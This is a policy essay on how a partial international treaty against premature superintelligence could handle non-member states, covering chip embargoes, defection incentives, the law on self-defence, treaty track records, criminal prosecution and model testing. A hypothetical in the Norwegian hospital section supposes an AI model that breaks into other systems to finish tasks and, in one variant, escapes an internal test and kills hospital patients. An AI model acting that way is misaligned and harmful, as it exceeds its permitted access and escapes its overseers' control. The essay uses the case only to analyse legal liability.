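The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that depends on the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make it safe. The Conjecture and ControlAI plan cites MIRI's treaty as an example of the limits and inspections that its members might accept.

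MIRI warns that a single reckless project outside the treaty could cause the catastrophe that members had given up so much to prevent. Researchers could move to a country without limits, and companies there could undercut companies in member states. Outsiders could also find more efficient ways to train AI, so that a dangerous system would need fewer chips. Monitoring even harmless outsiders would cost money, which might deter small countries from joining.

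Its main answer is to restrict non-members' access to chips. Members would move their own chips into monitored data centres and refuse to sell chips or chip-making equipment to non-members, whose existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also make it illegal for their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. A state can regulate its own citizens abroad, so this needs no consent from the country where they work.

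MIRI also proposes incentives to join. Member countries could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition.

If an outsider still moved towards superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, then launch cyberattacks and seize or disable hardware. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty would recognise a right to "narrow, targeted" military operations against facilities used for this work if nothing else worked.

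MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond when a state pursues a dangerous technology. North Korea faced severe sanctions but built nuclear weapons anyway, so sanctions alone may not be enough. Sabotage and military strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme, but the states responsible had much stronger armed forces than Iran.

A coalition without the United States and China would itself be short of chips, so it could not count on a chip shortage to hold back outsiders. MIRI says that if China, the United States and their close allies were all members, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make the best AI hardware. That seems right for now, and it is a good reason not to worry too much about a small country staying out of a treaty with those members.

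Members of an AI treaty would have to let others check how their chips were being used, even if every major power joined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a key question for any such agreement, and it is unclear whether governments would accept enough monitoring. A coalition of middle powers would avoid the hardest part of that negotiation, but only because the states with the most to hide would not take part.

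### Leaving when an outsider catches up

Finke considers when members of an AI treaty should be able to leave. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have joined, but that some states with much weaker AI industries have not. Treaty members limit the computing power used to train a model. A state outside the treaty then gets enough chips for a training run at that limit and starts building a data centre.

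The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period, so that a member could leave in time to stay ahead of the outsider. He notes that this assumes construction times stay the same and members cannot predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. If members controlled the chip supply, they could allow a longer period.

Under MIRI's proposed treaty, a departing state would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its monitored chip clusters and anything else it could use to build superintelligence. The remaining members could still act against it afterwards. These terms would stop a member from using the treaty to build up a lead and then leaving, but they would also make joining riskier. The landmine ban's exit clause gave frontline states a reason to leave before a war started, and a very strict exit clause in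 an AI treaty might keep cautious states from joining.

Neither approach fits a treaty among middle powers. Finke's emergency would exist from the first day, because the leading outsiders would already be far ahead. A member that left could not overtake them in four months or even twelve. It would more likely leave to escape American or Chinese penalties.

### Who controls the chips

The middle powers' best source of pressure is the supply chain for AI chips.

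| Part of the supply chain | Main companies or countries | First signatory of the Call? | Signed the US-led declaration of November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and others, United States | No | Yes |
| The most advanced lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | Yes | No |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC, Taiwan | No | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea; Micron, United States | No | South Korea and the United States did |
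| Materials and other equipment | Several companies, Japan | No | Yes |

The last column refers to the San Francisco Declaration, in which the United States and nine partners promised to protect AI supply chains and to work together against economic coercion and supply disruptions. The partners are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (VOA, 2026). All nine take part in Pax Silica, a group that the United States set up in December 2025 to strengthen technology supply chains.

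An embargo on the United States would be hard to reconcile with that promise. Japan and South Korea, two of the suppliers that an embargo would need, have made the promise. So has India, which could bring the coalition past the population threshold. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the declaration and the Call for Control. Signing both is consistent only as long as the Call's supporters don't try to use chip supplies against the United States.

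The Netherlands did not sign the declaration, but it could not easily act alone. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could stop the company's production about as quickly as the Dutch government could stop its exports. The Dutch already refuse to sell these machines to China, at American urging, so they have used much of their influence over China. They could still withhold older machines, spare parts and repairs, but China accounted for about a third of ASML's sales in 2025.

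The others would also suffer heavily. About three-quarters of TSMC's revenue in 2025 came from customers in North America, and semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion, and South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea. Leicht agrees that suppliers have real influence over AI development, but calls using that influence "economically suicidal".

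A dispute in autumn 2025 gave a small example of how China might respond. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plants, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would run out of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, so a dispute over the most advanced ones would probably be worse.

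A cut-off would also take time to work. American and Chinese companies could keep using the chips they have, and TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. The cut-off would first slow developers' expansion into new data centres, but a company close to superintelligence might not need many more chips.

A supplier that could seriously damage the United States with a chip embargo could also get a lot in return for not imposing one. The research organisation Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain in this way. Because the United States needs them to beat China, they would offer to help it stay ahead in return for a share of the benefits. A government that cares mainly about its own prosperity would find this more attractive than an embargo, but such a deal would speed up the development that the coalition wants to stop.

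### Pressure on one member at a time

The United States could weaken the coalition by winning over or pressuring individual members. It could offer South Korea lower tariffs, threaten the Netherlands with higher ones and remind the Baltic states that it helps to defend them. Leicht says the Conjecture and ControlAI plan has "no off-ramps" and offers great rewards to any member that defects. Chad's decision to leave the International Criminal Court after a phone call from Washington shows how defections might start, though most of the court's members have stayed.

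Conjecture and ControlAI's first answer is for all members to retaliate together, imposing the same penalties at the same time so that none stands out. In later discussion of the plan, its supporters admitted that the first version did not deal with pressure on individual members, and they suggested heavy penalties for any member that defected. Such penalties might hold an existing coalition together, but they would make governments more nervous about joining.

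They also argue that governments would resist if they believed superintelligence could kill everyone or end their countries' independence, because no American offer would then be worth accepting. This is probably true, but it means the coalition could hold only if leaders in several countries, and their successors, believed the danger was that great. The leaders who signed the Call wrote of serious risks to safety and security, which is a much weaker claim.

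### The ten-state game with a hostile outsider

In the ten-state example used for the ozone treaty, a state that joined lost 3, and each of the other states gained 1. Each outsider lost 0.5 from each member's trade ban, and no state retaliated.

Now suppose that a large country will never join and imposes a penalty of 2 on every member. A state that joins then loses 5, before counting the bans it avoids. It would take ten other members just to offset that loss, and there are only nine other states that could join, so no state gains by joining.

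| Other states inside | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 4.5 |

No state joins, even though each of the ten would get 4 if all of them joined and nothing without a treaty. A rule that the treaty takes effect only when all ten ratify would get them to join, because the last state to decide would be choosing between 4 and nothing. But once the treaty was in force, each state would gain 0.5 by leaving. They would stay only if a single departure ended the treaty, which would allow any member to destroy it.

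Fairly small changes can keep the coalition together. If the large country's punishment lowered each member's payoff by 1 instead of 2, all ten states would stay, because each would get 5 by staying and 4.5 by leaving. They would also stay if the punishment remained at 2 but each trade ban lowered an outsider's payoff by 0.6, since a state that left would then get only 3.6. In both cases, however, the coalition would need all ten states, and a single refusal would lead other members to start leaving.

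In the example, sharing retaliation among more members helps if the large country can do only a fixed amount of damage. If that total is 10, ten members suffer 1 each and the treaty survives. But if the large country can put a tariff on every member's exports, a bigger coalition just means more countries facing the tariff. The United States and China could probably impose such tariffs, though raising them on many countries at once would also hurt their own consumers.

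### When winning looks worth any price

Trade penalties work by making countries lose more than they gain from refusing to join. Conjecture and ControlAI think AI may be an exception. In their view, the first country to automate every major step of AI research would gain a growing lead, until nobody could resist that country. Nuclear weapons differ because a country that strikes first can still expect devastating retaliation.

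If American or Chinese leaders believed this, and thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept years of embargo for a chance at permanent dominance. Forethought gives the example of a future in which the United States produces 99 percent of the world's GDP. A country that expected to become that rich would have little reason to fear losing its trade with Europe.

The plan largely accepts this. It calls for the coalition to start early, before the superpowers think they are close, when ordinary diplomatic and economic pressure might still be enough. If the coalition starts late, the hope is that severe sanctions would at least slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare stronger measures. A shortage of new chips could well slow a programme, but the sanctions might also persuade its leaders to hurry while their existing chips still gave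 them an advantage.

The belief that the AI race is winner-take-all may be wrong. Rivals might copy a breakthrough within months, or the benefits might spread through trade. Trade penalties would then be more likely to change a superpower's mind, but threatening it with economic isolation or force would be much harder to justify.

### The claimed right of self-defence

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself when an attack is clearly about to happen. Training an AI model is not an attack in the ordinary sense, and the people doing it may intend no harm.

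Members of the coalition could promise not to criticise one another for striking a data centre, but this would not take away the rights of a country that had never joined, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council condemned the strike unanimously, with American support. Customary international law could change if many states came to regard some AI research as an attack, but the countries most affected would object from the start. MIRI's treaty has a stronger legal basis for such operations against its own members, which would have accepted the possibility when they joined, but not against outsiders.

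The military problem is worse than the legal one. None of the Call's first signatories has its own nuclear weapons, while the United States and China both do. Several signatories depend on American forces for defence, so they would be threatening the country that protects them. Even if they used cyberattacks instead of bombs, shutting down a major data centre could bring a military response.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to attack rivals' AI projects even without a treaty. They predict cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence first. In their argument, each great power can threaten its rivals with similar damage. A coalition of middle powers could threaten much less damage unless it included Britain, France or India.

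Britain may be the most likely of the three to join some kind of coalition. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would help lead a global agreement on AI, and the country will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But it was not among the first signatories of the Call, it has signed the American declaration on supply chains, and its nuclear missiles come from the United States. It is very unlikely to agree in advance to use force against American data centres.

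Publishing the red lines would reduce the risk that a government unknowingly provokes an attack. But if the plan's fixed steps bound members to escalate together, a mistaken report about a Chinese training run could commit twenty governments to sanctions before anyone had checked it. Conjecture and ControlAI could drop the self-defence clause and keep the trade measures. More countries might then join, but the strongest remaining penalty would be economic isolation, which a superpower might accept if it believed it was about to win.

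## What the cases have in common, and what carries over to AI

The table compares six treaties with the global minimum tax, which governments apply through their own laws.

| Agreement | Main outsiders | What reached them | How they responded | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Criminal Court | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel | Jurisdiction over crimes on members' territory | American sanctions and pressure on members to leave; Russian warrants for judges | Wanted leaders travel less; member governments appear to kill fewer civilians |
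| Landmine ban | United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan | Stigma and a shrinking legal market | The United States limited its use, then dropped the limits; Russia laid mines widely | Members destroyed over 55 million mines, but five have left |
| Nuclear test ban (not in force) | United States, China, Russia and six other named states | A shared norm and a sensor network | Most stopped testing but still refuse to ratify | Only North Korea is known to have tested since 1998 |
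| Nuclear weapons ban | All nine nuclear-armed states | Stigma and pressure on investors | A boycott and American letters urging withdrawal | Some funds sold shares; no state gave up a warhead |
| Ozone treaty | At first China, India and South Korea | Trade bans, plus money for poorer countries | They joined | Countries phased out nearly all the chemicals |
| Kyoto Protocol | United States, later Canada | No penalty | The United States stayed out and Canada left | Members cut emissions at home but perhaps not their carbon footprints |
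| Global minimum tax | United States | Top-up taxes on its companies | It threatened a retaliatory tax and won an exemption | Bermuda and other low-tax countries introduced new taxes |

Countries outside an agreement fought it hardest when it affected their own people or companies. The United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court and threatened investors over the minimum tax, but it mostly ignored the landmine ban, which places no obligations on countries that haven't joined. A mild American reaction to an AI treaty might therefore mean only that the treaty had little effect on American companies.

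The governments that changed course mostly needed something that members controlled. South Korea wanted export markets, and Bermuda would otherwise have given away tax revenue. Members had no comparable leverage over the largest military powers. China came closest to a real sacrifice when it stopped nuclear testing while negotiating the test ban.

The ozone treaty has the best record. *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances worldwide. But the United States supported it from the start, so it is poor evidence that a treaty can succeed if it begins without the largest producer.

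A great power's absence may also affect what other states do. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* models how one country's ratification changes the chances that others will ratify. In its model, American ratification of the 1992 climate convention noticeably changed Russia's probability of joining the same treaty, and even Brazil's probability of joining the landmine ban.

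### A wider check on the pattern

Seven cases are a small sample. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed the quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. They went through 24,096 records and found 224 such studies, as Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only 82 reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those results covered 53 treaties, a co-author, Mathieu Poirier, said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

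The studies measured very different things, from torture to pollution, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A Z-statistic far from zero means that a study detected a change clearly, though the change itself may be small.

In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They report no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. The main world trade agreement was associated with less child labour, while the UN's convention on children's rights was associated with more. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to improve their diplomatic standing,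 since breaking them has few consequences.

Members of a trade agreement can retaliate against only the country that broke its promise, which is hard to do under other kinds of treaty. If France breaks a tariff promise to Brazil, Brazil can raise its own tariffs on French goods alone. But a country that responds to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more hurts the whole world, including itself. Members of an AI treaty would face the same problem, because they could not sensibly answer an outsider's dangerous training run with one of their own.

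Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Arrangements for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. The study's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, set out the plan to compare treaties by enforcement, subject and number of members, so the team did not pick these comparisons after seeing the results.

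The evidence on enforcement is thin, though. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that nine of the 20 trade and finance treaties had enforcement mechanisms, as did two of the five environmental treaties and none of the other 28, so outside trade and finance the finding depends on two treaties. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. The ozone and Kyoto cases are better evidence than this review that penalties matter.

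The review may also miss treaties' effects on non-members. If a landmine ban makes governments everywhere more reluctant to use mines, a study that compares members with non-members will underestimate what the ban achieved.

Two other results bear on starting with a small group. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better. Poirier and Hoffman attribute this to large groups weakening a text until everyone can accept it, though small groups may also choose easier problems. Researchers found the largest effects when they measured around the time of signing, much smaller ones at ratification, and none once a treaty took effect. Hoffman's team thinks the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may instead sign when they have already decided to change, as they seem to have done with the IMF's rules on payments.

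### What Pearce would borrow from the court

Many ideas for enforcing an AI treaty come from arms control, in which inspectors check what governments are doing. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce of the Australian National University objects that private companies are likely to do most of the work on advanced AI. A limit on computing power would have to bind those companies and their researchers. Pearce therefore wants lawyers to study the International Criminal Court, which enforces international obligations against individuals.

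He would adopt the court's principle of complementarity, under which national authorities act first. He also recommends studying the duties to cooperate in Part 9 of the Rome Statute. A company's offices, developers and data centres may be in different countries, and an investigation could fail if one of those countries refused to help.

Pearce's third concern is that a company might develop a forbidden system in a country with weak rules and then profit from it in a country with strict ones. He calls this the "Lax AI Regulation Loophole". National regulators can inspect operations on their own soil, but he thinks it is unreasonable to expect each of them to review a company's conduct everywhere. He wants some form of international oversight, with penalties like those in the EU's AI Act.

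Pearce concedes that the International Criminal Court tries people, while an AI treaty would mainly concern companies, and that many people would find genocide far more heinous than breaking a limit on AI development. He thinks governments are unlikely to put AI under an international criminal court at all. He also assumes that states have already agreed on a treaty, which leaves open what to do about those that refuse.

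Complementarity could work with non-member states, as it does at the court, but the cooperation duties would be less useful. War crimes leave witnesses and physical evidence where they happen, often in a member state. The evidence that a company released a model recklessly would mostly be test results and internal messages on its own servers, and if the company were based in a non-member state, that state would have no duty to hand them over.

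### An American company and a Norwegian hospital

Suppose Norway joins a treaty that makes it a crime to release an AI model while knowingly ignoring a serious risk to life. A Californian company's tests show that its model sometimes breaks into other computer systems to finish a task, but senior managers release it anyway, and the company sells access to it in Norway. The model then shuts down a Norwegian hospital's network, and patients die.

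The managers who saw the test results and approved the release are the obvious people to charge. An engineer who helped train the model but never saw the results did not knowingly ignore anything. A Norwegian customer who switched off the model's safeguards might share the blame.

Prosecutors might also want to charge the company. The International Criminal Court cannot try companies, but Norwegian courts can fine them, and the treaty could give an international court the same power. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, an international court, set a small precedent by convicting a newspaper's publishing company of contempt.

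Jurisdiction would be fairly simple to establish. The company sold the model in Norway and the deaths happened there, so prosecutors would not need to interpret territory as broadly as the judges did in the Myanmar case.

Arresting the managers would be harder. They would be safe at home, because the United States would almost certainly refuse to surrender them. But any member could arrest them if they visited or changed planes there, and they would not have the immunity that a sitting president can claim.

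But a government that made such an arrest would be taking a serious risk. In December 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the request of the United States. Nine days later China detained two Canadians and held them until she went home in September 2021. The American campaign against the court suggests that the United States would also retaliate for the arrest of a well-known American executive, probably with sanctions or tariffs.

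A court could reach the company's money more easily than its people. It could fine the company and collect from its bank accounts or customers in member states, without waiting for anyone to travel there. This favours the kind of penalty Pearce prefers, at least against companies with large revenues inside the coalition.

Suppose instead that the company never released the model, but it escaped from an internal test in California and reached the hospital over the internet. A crime of reckless deployment might not apply, because nobody had deployed the model. If the treaty also made it a crime to cause deaths by recklessly losing control of an AI system, the deaths would be part of the offence, which would give Norway jurisdiction.

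Training alone is the hardest case for the territorial approach. If a company in Texas trains a forbidden model that has not yet harmed anyone abroad, no part of the crime has happened in a member state. Members could prosecute their own citizens who worked there, as MIRI proposes, but would have no ordinary basis for charging the Americans. International law lets every state try pirates, but extending that rule to AI developers would require wide agreement, and the countries that host most of them would object.

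A prosecution also comes after the harm. The prospect of one might make managers more careful to avoid harming a hospital, but it would add little to their fear of a disaster they didn't expect anyone to survive.

### Stigma and a valuable technology

Campaigners stigmatized landmines partly by arguing that armies could manage without them. Few governments would believe they could manage without advanced AI, which they see as a source of wealth and military power. A general stigma against the technology therefore seems unlikely.

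Stigma can attach to a particular way of using something valuable, though. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even against an enemy that had none. A government that used them would severely damage its reputation and might start a nuclear war. But the taboo has not persuaded the nuclear powers to give up the weapons.

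An AI taboo might similarly cover certain acts, such as releasing a powerful model without testing it. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes testing before release as the two countries' strongest point of agreement. Members could build on this as the landmine campaign built on the duty to spare civilians. The taboo could also cover giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar whose book Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, thinks that limits of this kind are gaining support and that bans on AI techniques are less promising.

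Secrecy makes a taboo on training much harder to maintain. The whole world would know within hours if a country used a nuclear weapon, but a company can train a model without outsiders learning what it can do. Governments also apply norms less strictly to countries they sympathise with. Chesterman notes that many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's autonomous weapons because they support its defence against Russia, despite widespread fears that such weapons will become normal.

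Individual scientists may be easier to influence than governments. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, although China had not joined the European treaty that forbids such editing. But China's government had little to lose by punishing him, and it might protect a researcher whose work promised a decisive lead in AI.

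*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more hopefully that leaders would have no reason to defy a ban on superintelligence if they understood that building it would be suicidal. It says that people who expect a country to defy the ban are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone.

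That is right if they come to share the belief. A treaty would then need much less enforcement, and its members could concentrate on checking for mistakes. But the governments most likely to stay outside are those that think the odds are good, and a partial treaty has to deal with them while they still think so.

### Testing without the leading models

The nuclear test-ban network can detect a large explosion in a country that refuses to cooperate, because the ground carries the shock across borders. AI training produces no such signal. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but they cannot show what its chips are computing.

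A group without the United States and China could still test any model that companies sold or published. It could study downloadable models closely and query the others through the services customers use. It would usually not see models that a company kept for itself, or versions without safeguards, unless the company agreed or a law such as the AI Act required access.

The group could build on existing government bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the United States. It proposes an international network of such institutes that could pause a model's development if the risks were unacceptable. Under a partial treaty, the network could do this only within members' borders.

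Even with good access, the institutes could not certify that a model was safe. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute saying that evaluations cannot yet do this. Small changes in a question's wording can alter the result, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm.

A positive result can be hard to interpret too. A model that answers difficult questions about biology may be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. The researcher Luca Righetti therefore recommends tests that would convince policymakers that a danger is real. One option is a trial that randomly gives some non-experts access to a model and compares their progress with that of the rest. Members could run such trials safely by using harmless substitutes, and publish enough of the results to influence governments outside the group. But they would be testing models already on sale while the developers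 worked on newer ones.

Incident reporting depends less on the developers' help. Members could require hospitals, banks and power companies on their territory to report harm involving AI, whichever country the model came from. Together, the members might notice a pattern that no country would see alone. They would still miss most near-accidents inside American and Chinese companies.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) finds that safety rules often begin in one country or region. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, led first to changes in the United States and later contributed to international standards. The paper also warns that some safety research makes AI more capable or requires capable AI. Treaty members would therefore have to decide which findings to publish, since some might help a reckless developer.

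Safety research may be the shared work least harmed by the absence of the great powers. AI Impacts compares the technical problem of controlling superintelligence to deflecting an asteroid, where one country's success could protect everyone. The comparison is imperfect because an asteroid needs deflecting only once, while every developer of superintelligence would have to use the solution.

### Total effort and the weakest link

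*Why cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) distinguishes global public goods that depend on countries' combined efforts from those that depend on the country that contributes least.

Protecting the ozone layer depends on total effort, because each tonne of CFCs that a country avoids helps a little. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book, explains that polio eradication depends on the weakest link, because it can succeed only if all countries take part. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* uses the older example of dykes around an island, where the lowest dyke determines how well the island is protected.

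The benefits of the International Criminal Court depend on the total effort put in, so it can do some good without reaching every case. It did some by convicting a Darfur militia leader, even though it has not tried Vladimir Putin. Many AI harms can also be reduced in part. For example, a coalition that prevented half the AI-assisted fraud in its own countries would have achieved something.

An AI catastrophe may be closer to a weakest-link problem. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, is concerned with superintelligence emerging anywhere on Earth. If one outsider built a system that nobody could control, a hundred members would not be protected even if they had all held back.

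The usual remedy for a weak link is to help it. Rich countries pay for polio vaccines in poor ones because they benefit from eradication too. With frontier AI, the weakest links would be the two most powerful states, which do not need financial help and are hard to threaten.

AI Impacts points to another of Barrett's categories, mutual restraint, in which countries provide a good by not doing something. His examples include not using nuclear weapons. The category fits the race to superintelligence well, because the main task is to persuade governments and companies to hold back. Restraint is also hard to enforce, since each government or company may gain by breaking the rule.

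### What delay and preparation could add

The weakest-link argument is strongest if a developer outside the treaty is certain to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is only possible, each developer that stops reduces the risk. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If eight of them stop, the combined chance falls from about 9.6 percent a year to about 2 percent.

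A coalition without the United States and China would probably leave out the countries that pose the most danger. Suppose two outsiders each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and eight members each have a 0.1 percent chance. If all the members stop, the combined chance falls only from about 10.5 percent to 9.8 percent. These figures are invented, but the benefit would be small as long as most of the danger comes from outsiders at the frontier of AI development.

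Members could do more by slowing the outsiders, for example by withholding chips or equipment. A delay would help if researchers used the time to make AI safer or governments used it to negotiate. Otherwise it would mostly postpone the danger. If the annual chance of a catastrophe stayed at 9.8 percent, the chance of one within ten years would be about 64 percent.

Having fewer developers might also make a later agreement easier, because Washington and Beijing would have less reason to fear that a third country would overtake them while they held back. But members that stopped developing AI early would give up influence over how others built it.

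The best reason to start a treaty without every country may be that it prepares rules in advance. Chesterman argues that major changes to international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. If an AI accident persuaded the great powers to accept limits, they could act faster with tested rules and people trained to apply them.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which countries first develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work and may later halt it worldwide. A smaller group of countries could test the monitoring in its own data centres and work on details that experts still dispute. For example, Scholefield and colleagues found that proposed international agreements would start regulating models at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ training operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

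The United States and China might still reject rules that other countries had written, or change them to suit themselves, though they would at least have a text to argue about. But a plan that relies on an accident to change their minds works only if the first serious accident is small enough to leave time for a treaty.
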